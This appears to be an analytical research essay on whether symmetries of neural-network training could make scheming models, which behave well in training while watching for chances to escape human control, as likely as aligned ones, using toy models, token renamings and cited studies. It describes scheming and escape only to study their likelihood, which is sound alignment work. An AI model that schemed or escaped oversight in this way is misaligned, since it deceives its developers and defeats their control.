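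A symmetry of the function is also a symmetry of the loss. A symmetry of the loss on every data point preserves the loss on any batch and on average over any distribution. The examples show that the reverse doesn't hold. A symmetry connecting an aligned model with a schemer would have to allow different behaviour outside the training data. Data-dependent and distribution symmetries both allow this.

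### Why equal loss does not give equal odds

Preserving the loss is a very weak condition. Suppose an ordinary image classifier and a sabotaged one have the same training loss. A transformation that swaps these two settings of the weights and leaves all others unchanged is reversible and preserves the loss at every point in weight space. If that were enough for equal odds, training would be equally likely to produce any two networks with equal loss. This is the assumption behind the strict counting argument, and calling it a symmetry doesn't support it.

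The exchange fails because it doesn't preserve the gradient steps. A run that ends at the ordinary classifier approaches it through nearby weights, which the exchange leaves in place. The exchanged run would follow the same path and then jump to the sabotaged classifier at the last moment, which gradient descent doesn't do. Rescaling *u* and *v* also preserves the loss but not the steps, though the mismatch is less extreme.

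Shifting the weights by (*t*, −2*t*) does leave the gradient steps unchanged. The gradient in the regression example is (2*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 3) times (2, 1), and the shift doesn't change 2*w*₁ + *w*₂. A run from a shifted start therefore takes the same steps as the original and stays shifted by the same amount. For example, the start (1, 0) leads to (1.4, 0.2), and the same start shifted by (1, −2) to (2, −2) leads to (2.4, −1.8). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly.

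The initialization keeps the shift from being a symmetry of training. If each weight is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1, the density at (1, 0) is about 33 times the density at (2, −2). This ratio carries over to the final weights, so training is about 33 times as likely to end near (1.4, 0.2) as near (2.4, −1.8). With a standard deviation of 10 the ratio would be only about 1.04, so a very wide initialization would make the shift almost a symmetry of training. The reflection doesn't require a wide initialization, because it keeps every starting point at the same distance from zero.

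### The price of treating all directions alike

Symmetries that change the function have measurable consequences. A training method that respects such a symmetry cannot do better on a task than on its transformed version, even if only one of the two comes up in practice.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives an early result of this kind for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features, when most of the features are irrelevant. With a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty), the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. But for any rotation-equivariant method, including logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, the number needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features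 (summarized in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning*, 2023).

Li and colleagues restate the reasoning behind the lower bound. Suppose there are 1,000 features and the label is the sign of the first one.

1. If we rotate the inputs, the label becomes the sign of some weighted mix of all 1,000 features. A suitable rotation can produce any mix.
2. A rotation-equivariant method has exactly the same error on the rotated task as on the original. So if it can learn the original from *n* examples, whatever the distribution of inputs, it can also learn every mix from *n* examples.
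3. There are sets of 1,000 inputs that the mixes can label in every possible way, so the labels of some of these inputs reveal nothing about the labels of the others. By a standard theorem, a method that can learn every mix must sometimes need a number of examples proportional to 1,000.

The L1 penalty avoids this because learning with it is not invariant under every rotation, as *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) also points out. The penalty is lower when the weight is on one feature than when a rotation has spread it over many.

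*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that if rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, a rotation-equivariant method has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem. It notes that the theorem extends easily to other groups of transformations. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) explains that a rotation-equivariant method has to spread its effort over many irrelevant directions.

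### A task where half the seeds must be wrong

Li and colleagues also give an example in which the symmetry can be followed by hand. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1 and appears at a random position. The label is the sign of that number. A person would guess the rule after a few examples.

Suppose *d* is 1,000 and a fully connected network trains on 499 examples. At least 501 positions never come up in training, so a new input has at least an even chance of using one of them. Say it uses position 7. Reversing the sign of entry 7 leaves the training set unchanged, because every training input has a zero there, but it turns a new input with 1 in position 7 into one with −1. Equivariance implies that the network answers "positive" with the same probability *p* for both inputs. It is wrong with probability 1 − *p* when the entry is 1 and *p* when it is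 −1, which averages to 1/2. The total error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Li and colleagues state the result for methods that are equivariant under all rotations and reflections, and their argument uses inner products. The version here uses only sign flips, so it also covers Adam when the initial weights are symmetric about zero.

In a linear network, the failure occurs because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the matching input. The input at position 7 is always zero during training, so its weight never changes. The network's answer for that position is therefore the sign of the weight's random initial value, which is wrong for half of all seeds. A network that uses one shared weight for all positions can learn the task from a single example, because what it learns about one position applies to the rest.

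In this example, a symmetry guarantees equal odds for two opposite ways of treating inputs that training never covered, which is what the strict counting argument would need. The guarantee holds only because the training data contain no information about position 7 and neither the architecture nor the initialization favours one sign.

### A larger gap, and a test on images

Ng's argument shows that each rotation-equivariant method has some hard task, but it doesn't rule out that a task that is hard with one step size might be easy with another. Li and colleagues give a single task that is hard for all such methods. Each input is 2*d* independent draws from a bell curve, and the label is whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. To get below a certain fixed error, any rotation-equivariant method needs a number of examples that grows like *d*², while a two-layer convolutional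 network needs a number that doesn't depend on *d*.

The *d*² comes from counting rotated versions of the task. Some of these versions involve an arbitrary rotation in *d* dimensions, which takes *d*(*d* − 1)/2 numbers to specify, or 4,950 when *d* is 100. The inputs don't reveal which rotation applies, because their distribution is the same in every direction, and each label supplies at most one bit of information. An equivariant method therefore needs enough labels to determine thousands of numbers. The convolutional network already treats the inputs within each half alike, so it only has to learn how to weigh two totals against each other.

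Li and colleagues tested a version of this task on 32 by 32 pixel colour images, using both random noise and ordinary photographs. The label was whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks with 10 channels in each hidden layer consistently did better than fully connected networks with thousands of hidden units per layer. The theorem doesn't cover photographs, because a random rotation of all the pixel values would turn a photograph into something like noise. The experiment suggests that the fully connected networks' disadvantage doesn't depend on perfectly symmetric data.

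Adam isn't rotation-equivariant, so the *d*² bound doesn't apply to it. However, Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound for permutation-equivariant methods. Each input is a row of *d* pixels, two white and the rest black, that wraps around at the ends. The task is to tell whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one pixel between them. If pixels 7 and 8 are black in every training image, swapping them leaves the training set unchanged. But the swap turns an image with white pixels 6 and 7 into one with white pixels 6 and 8, which has the opposite label. A permutation-equivariant method needs at least *d*/10 examples to reduce its expected error to 1/4, which is 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels. Nine examples are enough for a convolutional network that fits its training data to learn the task perfectly with 99% probability.

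### Measuring how much a symmetry costs

Abbe and Boix-Adserà generalize these results by measuring how much a target function resembles its own transformed versions. Let *f* be the function that training should learn and *G* a group of transformations of the inputs. They define the alignment as

*C* = max over *h* of E_*g*[(E_*x*[*f*(*gx*)*h*(*x*)])²],

where E_*x* is the average over inputs, E_*g* is the average over transformations *g* drawn evenly from *G*, and *h* is any function whose average square is 1. One can think of *h* as a guess made before seeing any data. The inner average is the guess's correlation with one transformed version of the target, and the alignment is the best average squared correlation that any single guess can achieve. If it is tiny, the transformed versions are so varied that no guess resembles many of them.

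The theorem assumes that training is equivariant under *G*, that the input distribution is invariant under *G*, and that training adds some noise to every gradient step. Under these assumptions, if the alignment is tiny, training is very unlikely to do noticeably better than a trivial baseline, such as always answering zero, unless it takes an enormous number of steps, very large steps or steps with very little noise.

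For example, suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of ten particular entries. A programmer could write this function in one line. But reordering the entries can turn it into the product of any other ten, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten entries from 100. Different products are uncorrelated, so the alignment is one in 17 trillion. If the step size, the noise and the cap on gradients make their combined factor in the theorem equal 1, the chance of noticeable progress within a million steps is at most about one in 4,000.

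These limits come from the symmetry, not from gradient descent itself. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that a carefully designed network with suitable starting weights can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. Ordinary fully connected networks can't, because their training treats all the inputs alike. Another of their examples is a function that adds up a list of 1s and −1s and takes the remainder after division by 8. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, stochastic gradient descent on a fully connected network with normally distributed starting weights cannot learn this function from noisy labels in a reasonable time. A network that could learn it would also succeed if someone had secretly reversed the signs of some inputs, and so would solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

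Symmetry doesn't explain every failure to learn. Reordering the 100 entries and flipping their signs can change only the sign of their product, so the product's alignment is 1 and the theorem sets no limit. Yet in earlier experiments, stochastic gradient descent from a bell-curve initialization failed to learn this function. Abbe and Boix-Adserà know of no symmetry that explains this, and they show that a different symmetric initialization makes the function efficiently learnable.

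### Symmetric averages of lopsided networks

Lower bounds on examples and steps are indirect evidence of a symmetry. A more direct approach is to create a symmetry by data augmentation and compare networks trained from many seeds. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) studied ensembles, which average the outputs of networks that differ only in their seeds.

In an infinitely wide network, the average output over all seeds is provably exactly equivariant if the training set contains every transformed version of every example. This average depends on the data through a kernel, a fixed rule for how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. In a fully connected network, rotating both inputs doesn't change the kernel, so rotating only a new input has the same effect as rotating all the training inputs the opposite way. The training set already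 contains every rotation of every example, so rotating the set only reorders its examples, and the average output stays the same. The argument works for any input, however unlike the training data, and at any moment in training.

Gerken and Kessel tested finite networks on a simple model of a magnet, a five-by-five grid in which every cell holds 1 or −1. They trained the networks on all four rotations of each grid to predict its energy, which doesn't change when the grid makes a quarter turn. They then tested the networks on grids of random numbers, typically about 20 times larger than the training values. Predictions for the four rotations of the same grid varied by about 82% of a typical energy for individual networks, but by only about 0.8% for the averages of large ensembles of wide networks.

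In another test, convolutional networks trained on rotated pictures of clothing classified handwritten digits, which were not in their training data. On average, a single network gave the same answer as for the upright digit in 3.41 of the four orientations, compared with 3.85 for an ensemble of 100 networks.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* extends the proof to finite networks and tests how much its conditions on the architecture and the initialization matter. The experiments trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with random quarter turns, then counted how many of the four orientations of an ordinary photograph got the same answer from the ensemble. The average was 3.89 with a symmetric filter, 3.66 with a lopsided one, and 3.82 with a lopsided one whose unmatched weights started at zero. A small violation of the conditions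 therefore did only limited damage here. The ensembles that started without the symmetry also seemed to become more symmetric during training. This might mean that training pulls other distributions toward symmetric ones, but nobody has proved it.

A symmetric average does not establish equal odds. If a quarter of the networks output 3 and the rest output −1, the average is zero, the same as if half output 1 and half output −1. The experiments measured only averages and agreement between orientations, so the claim of equal odds rests on the proof for finite networks, which shows that the whole distribution of weights is symmetric.

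### How asymmetric are real datasets?

Without augmentation, the outcome depends on whether the data already have the symmetry. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) devised a simple test for this in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* They apply random transformations to half of a dataset, train a classifier to tell the two halves apart, and measure its accuracy on new examples. If the data are perfectly symmetric, no classifier can do better than 50%. If every object always appears in one recognizable orientation, the accuracy can approach 100%.

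The best possible accuracy is lower for a small group of transformations. With quarter turns, a quarter of the randomly turned images are upright by chance, and the classifier will label them as originals. They make up an eighth of all the images, so the limit is 87.5%. On the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the classifier reached 86.9%, so it could detect nearly every turn. Under rotations in three dimensions, it reached 93.9% on ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of everyday objects, and 98.3% on QM9, a collection of small molecules. The software that generated these molecules can align them automatically, even though molecules have no natural upright position.

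The asymmetry can affect what networks learn. Without augmentation, a network classified 78% of the ModelNet40 objects correctly in their usual orientation but only 17% after random rotations. Training on randomly rotated objects lowered accuracy on the usual orientation to 62%, evidently because orientation helps to identify an object. On QM9, however, training with random rotations often improved predictions even for unrotated molecules. This may be because small pieces of a molecule point in many directions even when whole molecules are aligned. When Lawrence and colleagues repeated the test on small neighbourhoods of atoms, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 65.9%, so the dataset is much closer to rotationally symmetric in its small parts than as a whole.

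A high score proves that a dataset lacks the tested symmetry, but a score near 50% could also mean that the classifier was too weak to detect the asymmetry. The test also requires someone to choose the transformation in advance, and it checks only the inputs, while the corollary about equal odds requires the labels to match as well.

Lawrence and colleagues also examined text that other researchers had used to train a language model to design crystals. Each text lists a crystal's atoms in an order that makes no physical difference. Yet a classifier could tell the original lists from shuffled ones with 95% accuracy, because the originals followed conventions about the order. The researchers who built the language model had already noticed that shuffling the atoms in training made the model generate worse crystals.

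## Could a symmetry of training exchange an aligned goal for a scheming one?

The symmetries in the previous examples exchange pixels, signs or orientations, but the strict counting argument requires one that exchanges motives. A symmetry of training that paired each aligned model with a schemer would make the two models in each pair equally likely, whatever else training favours. Equal likelihood is the assumption that Carlsmith doubts.

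### What an exchange would have to do

No published work appears to state the conditions for such a symmetry, but one can infer them from the theorem about paired runs and the definition of a schemer. As before, *g* transforms the data (here both inputs and outputs), and *M* is the matching change of weights. Then:

1. *g* must leave the training data unchanged, apart from the order of the examples. If the model learns by acting in an environment, the environment must also answer transformed actions with transformed results.
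2. The weights *Mw* must have the same loss as *w*, for all weights and not only for trained ones.
3. *M* must leave the distribution of starting weights unchanged.
4. *M* must commute with the training steps.
5. The transformation must turn aligned functions into scheming ones.

Under the first four conditions, any set of functions is as probable as its transformed version. Let *A* be the set of aligned functions, *S* the set of scheming ones and *T* the transformation of functions that *g* and *M* produce. Then P(*A*) = P(*TA*). By the fifth condition, *TA* lies inside *S*, so P(*A*) ≤ P(*S*). If *T* also turns every schemer into an aligned model, the two probabilities are equal. One exchange would therefore establish, without counting goals, that scheming is at least as likely as alignment. For scheming to be more likely, there would have to be several schemers for each aligned model.

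The fifth condition is harder to meet than it looks. Let *x*\* again be an input that offers a real chance to escape human control. The schemer's response to *x*\* is its aligned partner's response to *g*⁻¹*x*\*, transformed by *g*. So *g*⁻¹*x*\* must be some other situation, in which the aligned model does something that *g* turns into escaping. That situation can't be in the training data either, because *g* only rearranges the training data and *x*\* isn't part of it.

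### Two cues that always agree

An exact exchange between two rules is easy to find in a very small model. A linear model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ to predict a label *y*, which is 1 or −1. In every training example, both inputs equal the label. The first input might record whether the developers approve of an action, and the second whether a log file lists it as approved.

The output on a training example is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*y*, so the squared-error loss is ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)². Its gradient is (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1) times (1, 1). Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ never changes. Training stops when the weights add up to 1. On an input where the cues disagree, such as (1, −1), the output is *w*₁ − *w*₂, which still has its value from the initial draw. The start (0.3, 0.1) leads to (0.6, 0.4), which gives 0.2 for this input and so follows the first cue. The start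 (0.1, 0.3) leads to (0.4, 0.6), which gives −0.2 and follows the second.

Here *g* swaps the two inputs and *M* swaps the two weights. Swapping the inputs leaves the training data, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), unchanged. Swapping the weights preserves the loss, and it preserves the initial distribution if both weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also commutes with gradient descent and Adam, as any reordering of the weights does, and it turns every model that follows the first cue into one that follows the second. So exactly half of all seeds produce a model that follows the first cue and half produce one that follows the second, whatever the width of the initial distribution.

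Now double the first cue, so that the training inputs are (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The doubling adds no information about the label. But the gradient is now a multiple of (2, 1), and the quantity that training never changes is *c* = *w*₁ − 2*w*₂. The final weights are

*w*₁ = (2 + *c*)/5 and *w*₂ = (1 − 2*c*)/5.

When the cues disagree, as in the input (2, −1), the output is (3 + 4*c*)/5, so its sign matches the second cue only if *c* is below −0.75. If the starting weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1, then *c* has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the output follows the second cue for about one seed in 2,500. With a standard deviation of 1, it does so for about 37% of seeds. When the starting weights are small, the output almost always follows the larger cue because training supplies nearly all of the final weights and increases the weight on the larger cue twice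 as fast.

Training with the doubled cue still has a function-changing symmetry, the same reflection in the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1) that appeared in the regression example. The reflection leaves both training inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of *c*, so *c* = 0.2 and *c* = −0.2 are equally likely. These two models give different outputs for the input (2, −1), 0.76 and 0.44, but both follow the first cue. The reflection therefore meets the first four conditions without exchanging the two rules.

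### Renaming the vocabulary

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token internally with an embedding, a list of adjustable numbers. The natural candidates for *g* are renamings, which permute the tokens of the vocabulary.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) gives a short argument that a language model's weights can be adjusted to fit any renaming of its tokens. If one permutes the embeddings and the weights that produce the output probabilities to match the new names, the model gives every renamed text the probability it gave the original. This works because the rest of the network gets information about a token's identity only from its embedding. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) follows the signals through a transformer layer by layer to prove a broader version, in which the coordinates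 inside the network can also be permuted. The normalization steps allow this because the mean and spread of a list of numbers don't depend on their order.

If the embeddings start as independent draws from one distribution, every renaming therefore meets the second, third and fourth conditions, except for the requirement that the data stay the same. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000! renamings, a number with 213,237 digits. The earlier swap of "cat" and "dog" is one of them, and it fails only because it changes the training text. The remaining questions are whether any renaming leaves the text looking the same, and whether such a renaming would exchange motives.

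In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) work out which renamings preserve a task. In one task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat whatever followed it. Every renaming preserves this task because the identity of the tokens doesn't matter. Other tasks require the model to memorize fixed relations between tokens, and only renamings that preserve those relations preserve the task. With six tokens in three memorized pairs, for instance, only 48 of the 720 possible renamings keep partners together, since there are six ways to order the pairs and two ways to arrange the tokens within each pair. Facts that the model must learn about particular words thus remove symmetries, and ordinary text contains an enormous number of such facts.

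Musat and colleagues also studied cases where several circuits (working parts of the network) could solve the same task. The starting weights determined which circuit the network learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of starting weights that led to each. This resembles the case of the two cues. But the regions can differ in size unless a symmetry exchanges the circuits, and the result concerns a simplified transformer.

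Renaming tokens can exchange an intended rule for an unintended one if the training text is constructed to allow it. In a hypothetical example, developers add two invented tokens, *dax* and *wug*, to the vocabulary. Each training prompt contains both in random order, each followed by "yes" or "no". The same word always follows both tokens, and that word is the correct answer. The developers intend the model to answer with the word after *dax*. Swapping the names *dax* and *wug* leaves the training text exactly as likely as before, so if the words after the two tokens sometimes differ after training, models that favour the word after *wug* will be exactly as common as models that favour the word after *dax*.

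The tie depends on the two tokens having no other meaning. If the developers used "staff approval" and "log entry" instead, these words would also appear in many other contexts in the model's training text, and the renaming would no longer preserve that text. The problem is worse for a schemer, because it has to plan, and for that it needs to know what developers, logs and escapes are and how they relate. It learns this from text that uses each of these words differently.

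Training on tasks adds another obstacle when a program checks the answers. A Python interpreter will still run code if someone consistently renames its variables, but not if they exchange the keywords "if" and "return". The interpreter's own keywords stay the same, so the first condition fails for any renaming that changes a keyword.

### Does text look the same after any renaming?

An exact match is easy to rule out for common words. In a fixed collection of text, a token can only be swapped with one that occurs exactly as often. "The" is the most common word in ordinary English, so it can't be swapped with anything. Rare tokens often tie, but their neighbours must match too, as must the neighbours' neighbours. Two serial numbers that each occur once in otherwise identical sentences might still be swapped. This suggests that any exact match would be confined to tokens whose meaning hardly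 matters.

Language has partial symmetries. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) reports that how often two months appear near each other, adjusted for how common each one is, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. April and June, for example, are related in much the same way as September and November. Moving every month in the text forward by one would therefore leave these pair statistics nearly unchanged.

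Other words break this match. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics about months occurring together, then computed embeddings from what was left. The months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and a handful of seasonal words was enough to recover it. A renaming that moved the months would therefore have to move the seasonal words too, and then everything associated with those. Karkada and colleagues also describe an idealized vocabulary whose words are spread evenly through the year and, unlike real words, differ only in season and frequency. If these words were also equally frequent, moving all of them forward together would preserve the statistics for every pair.

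Stronger evidence comes from code-breaking. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer that gave each character a new random embedding in every passage. The embeddings showed when a character recurred but not which character it was, so a passage in a secret alphabet was equivalent to the original as input. They then trained a small additional network to identify which letter each symbol stood for from the model's internal signals. After about 500 characters, its average precision was 99.6%.

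This is evidence against a match among letters. If some renaming left English looking the same, a passage would fit two keys equally well, and no method could be right more than half the time about the letters on which the keys differ. The precision figure matters most here, because good prediction alone would not rule out a match. The model came fairly close to an ordinary one at predicting the next character, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of options it was choosing between) of 3.38 against 2.00. But Huang and colleagues prove that, in a long enough passage, an ideal model of this kind predicts well for any language, since any remaining doubt about the key no longer affects the prediction of the next symbol. Their deciphering test also covers only characters. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model caught up with an ordinary one much more slowly, because most words don't recur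 often enough in 512 tokens to be identified.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whole meanings. Some models turn each passage of text into a single list of numbers, also called an embedding, so that similar passages get similar lists. Two such models generally produce lists that can't be compared directly. Jha and colleagues trained a translator from one model's lists to another's, using a million passages for one model and a million different ones for the other, so no passage appeared in both forms. The translator had to produce lists that looked typical of the second model, preserve the similarities between passages, and recover the original list after translating there and back.

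In tests between text-only models, the translator picked the right passage out of 8,192 between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. If passages could be matched with other passages in a way that nearly preserved the similarities between them, a second translation would have fitted the unpaired data about equally well, and the translator could easily have learned that one instead. Its success therefore counts against any such matching that pairs a large share of ordinary passages with different ones.

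The experiment doesn't settle the question for scheming. It matched two models' embeddings with each other, not language with itself, and an embedding leaves out much of what a passage contains. The reported translators were also the best of several attempts. For one pair of unrelated models, only three of fifteen seeds reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and some of the others may have been converging on a wrong match. On medical records, accuracy for some pairs fell to 1%. A match that was wrong only on very rare passages would also hardly affect the score, and real chances to escape human control are very rare in text.

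### Why most self-matches are the wrong kind

The translator's success is surprising because data of this kind usually have many matches with themselves. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) defines such a match as a continuous, reversible map that leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. For a bell curve, reflecting every value about the mean is one such map. If a correct translation fits the target distribution, so does the reflection followed by that translation. This is how image translators that match only distributions can turn a handwritten 7 into a different digit. Earlier work that Shrestha and colleagues cite shows that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has matches of this kind.

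The data distribution can have many symmetries that training lacks. Suppose waiting times for a bus follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. Exchanging the shortest waits with the longest by rank swaps one minute with about 23.5 minutes and leaves the distribution unchanged. But a model that multiplies the waiting time by a weight can't undo this exchange by changing the weight, because the exchange isn't a multiplication. Similarly, exchanging two whole passages of text that are equally common preserves the distribution of passages, but permuting the embeddings can't undo it, because that would also affect every other passage that contains the same words.

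So an exchange has to preserve the distribution of the data and also have a matching change of weights, and it is hard to do both. Arbitrary rearrangements of the data can easily preserve the distribution, but no change of weights matches them. Renamings always have a matching change of weights, but the evidence from months, letters and embeddings suggests that they don't preserve the distribution of ordinary text. This is a strong reason to doubt that an exchange is possible, but not a proof, because one could try transformations other than renamings, and no published theorem lists all the symmetries of training a transformer.

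Reversing the order of the text is another candidate symmetry. Sahasrabudhe argues that reversed text poses the same training problem as ordinary text. However, the proof also reverses the network's reading direction, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary network that has to predict earlier words from later ones. Sahasrabudhe agrees that language is not reversible. The lowest achievable loss per token is the same in both directions, but the two texts look different.

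### Does a schemer's extra reasoning rule out a match?

Schemers have to do some reasoning that other models can skip. As Carlsmith describes it, they must work out that behaving well in training will serve their long-term goal, and they must keep checking for chances to escape. This extra reasoning might seem to rule out a one-to-one match with aligned models.

A match in the bare sense of pairing the members of two sets doesn't require the members to be alike. The partners under a symmetry of training, however, have a good deal in common. Four consequences follow from the conditions above, though no source seems to have drawn them for schemers:

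- Partners have the same training loss at every step.
- If *M* is orthogonal, they have the same sum of squared weights.
- If *g* only renames tokens, they write equally long answers to matching inputs, including any reasoning they write down first.
- The loss has the same number of flat directions around both, meaning independent directions in which small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.

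If aligned models and schemers differ systematically in any of these respects, no exchange of the corresponding kind is possible. Carlsmith thinks there is probably a difference in performance, because a schemer's extra reasoning uses capacity that could otherwise earn reward. If he is right, no exact exchange exists. Developers might be able to increase the difference by putting models under time pressure or by making real opportunities hard to tell from traps.

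If training doesn't penalize a schemer's extra reasoning, an exchange remains possible in principle, because an aligned model might do a similar amount of thinking about something else. For example, it could keep checking for chances to report a security flaw to its developers, and a renaming might match "report" with "escape". But an exchange has to work for aligned models in general. If some aligned models do the task without checking for anything, the models they are exchanged with don't check for anything either, so those models are not schemers. The extra reasoning therefore rules out an exchange unless nearly every aligned model that training is likely to produce has matching reasoning.

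A difference in flat directions would also be evidence against such a symmetry. Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace that once a model behaves well only as a means to power, the content of its final goal may no longer affect its behaviour in training, so the goal could "float around" among many that would all lead to scheming. An aligned model's goal has less room to drift because its behaviour in training depends directly on that goal. If this is right, schemers have flat directions that aligned models lack. Nobody has measured this, and an aligned model might have other flat directions that make up the difference.

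### Training data that never separate the two goals

The best case for an exchange is that the training data might never distinguish the two goals, however many examples the developers add. With ordinary models, developers can often settle an ambiguity by adding an example. When two cues are equal, adding the input (1, −1) with label 1 forces the weights to (1, 0), and every seed then follows the first cue. But a capable schemer behaves well on every input that it believes is part of training, so a fake chance to escape separates it from an aligned model only if the schemer believes the chance is real.

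Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, call the freedom that remains in such cases a contingent symmetry. It preserves everything a partly specified task requires but can still change the function. They divide a task into separate requirements and add these one at a time. In their minimal model, each independent requirement removes one freedom and turns one flat direction of the loss into a curved one. With the two equal cues, the training data require *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 and leave *w*₁ − *w*₂ free. The extra example then fixes the difference.

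However, a contingent symmetry need not be a symmetry of training. Its definition doesn't involve starting weights or training steps, and Ersoy and colleagues point out that solutions satisfying the same requirements need not all belong to one orbit. In the doubled-cue example, any weights with 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly, including countless solutions that follow the second cue. Yet with small starting weights, training finds one of those solutions for only about one seed in 2,500. When the data don't distinguish two goals, the odds of learning each one depend on the architecture, the initialization and the optimizer, and the odds can be very uneven.

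The data also must not separate the goals at any stage of training, because partners have equal losses at every step. Early in training, a model doesn't yet understand that it is being trained. Carlsmith notes that training then penalizes a schemer's goal whenever pursuing it means giving up reward. For example, a model that wants paperclips will collect fewer gold coins if it doesn't yet see why it should collect them. The data therefore separate the goals at that stage, even if they no longer would at the end.

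### A goal in a replaceable slot

Extreme goal realism holds that a model has a replaceable goal slot, which would seem to make an exchange as easy as possible. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, but the idea has some plausibility. Carlsmith observes that both schemers and other models will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. The two kinds of model might then differ mainly in which concept guides their choices, and switching that concept would be a small change to the weights.

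Even so, a replaceable slot is not by itself a symmetry of training. Being able to replace the goal in a finished network doesn't tell us how training filled the slot. A toy model with a single number makes the difference clear. (It is an illustration, not a model from the literature.)

Let the slot contain a number *s*, where 1 stands for the intended goal and −1 for a scheming one. An output of 1 represents good behaviour in training, and the loss is half the squared error. Before the model understands its situation, it acts directly on its goal, and the output is *s*. Once it understands, a schemer also behaves well, so the output becomes *s*². In the finished network, replacing 1 with −1 does not affect training performance, because both squares are 1.

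If the goal forms before the understanding, the loss is at first ½(*s* − 1)², and gradient descent with small steps takes *s* to 1 from any starting value. When the understanding forms, *s* = 1 still gives the right output, so *s* stays there and every seed ends with the intended goal.

If the understanding comes first, the loss is ½(*s*² − 1)² from the beginning. Replacing *s* with −*s* now preserves the loss at every value of *s* and commutes with the gradient steps. Training takes positive initial values of *s* to 1 and negative ones to −1. If the initialization is symmetric about zero, exactly half the seeds end with the scheming goal.

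The early stage could also favour the schemer. Carlsmith considers whether a long-term goal might do well from the start, before the model understands training. We could represent this early advantage in the toy model by making the first output −*s*, and every seed would then end at −1.

All three histories can end with the same machinery and the same replaceable slot, but the share of schemers is zero, one half or one, depending on the history. For a real model, equal odds would require the contents of the slot to be interchangeable from the initial draw through the end of training. That is unlikely if the slot points to concepts the model learned from text, because "what the developers want" and "paperclips" enter training with different frequencies and associations, much like the two cues when one was twice as large as the other.

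## How would a symmetry have to act for counting schemers to work?

A single symmetry that exchanged aligned models for schemers would make scheming at least as likely as alignment, but the counting argument requires scheming to be much more likely. Training would therefore need many such symmetries, each mapping the aligned models to a different set of schemers.

Let *A* be the set of aligned outcomes, and let *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ be transformations that each meet the conditions for an exchange. If the sets *T*₁*A*, …, *T*ₙ*A* do not overlap, then

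P(*A*) ≤ 1/(*n* + 1).

This follows because each transformation is a symmetry of training, so each set *T*ᵢ*A* has the same probability as *A*. None of these sets overlaps *A*, because they contain only schemers. Together with *A* they make *n* + 1 separate sets of equal probability, whose total probability, (*n* + 1)P(*A*), can't exceed 1.

The bound depends on the sets being separate. If two symmetries both map the aligned models to the paperclip schemers, P(*A*) can still be 1/2. Repeating a swap doesn't help either, because the second swap brings the aligned models back. But one transformation can be enough if repeating it keeps mapping the aligned models to new schemers, just as repeated quarter turns bring four different faces of a die to the top.

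Symmetries among schemers can also extend an exchange between aligned models and one kind of schemer to other kinds. If one symmetry carries aligned models to paperclip schemers and another carries paperclip schemers to staple schemers, applying both in turn carries aligned models to staple schemers. So it would matter that training treats paperclips and staples alike, provided that at least one symmetry connects aligned models to either kind of schemer.

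### One aligned outcome and nine schemers

Suppose training can end in only ten ways, one aligned and nine scheming. If the symmetries of training connect all ten, they are equally likely, so the probability of an aligned outcome is 10%.

If the symmetries only permute the nine schemers, each schemer has the same probability *q*, and the aligned outcome has probability 1 − 9*q*. Nothing else restricts *q*, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/9. Training that treats the nine schemers exactly alike could therefore produce an aligned model 99.1% of the time (*q* = 0.001) or 1% of the time (*q* = 0.11).

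Suppose each training prompt contains ten invented words, such as *dax* and *wug*, in random order. The same answer follows all ten, and the developers intend the model to rely on *dax*. Any renaming of the ten words leaves the training text equally likely, so if the answers differ after training, at most 10% of seeds can produce a model that follows *dax* alone. Now suppose *dax* always comes first in the prompt. The other nine words are still interchangeable, but swapping *dax* with one of them would change which word comes first. Training might then make nearly every model follow *dax*, or hardly any, depending on how it treats the first position.

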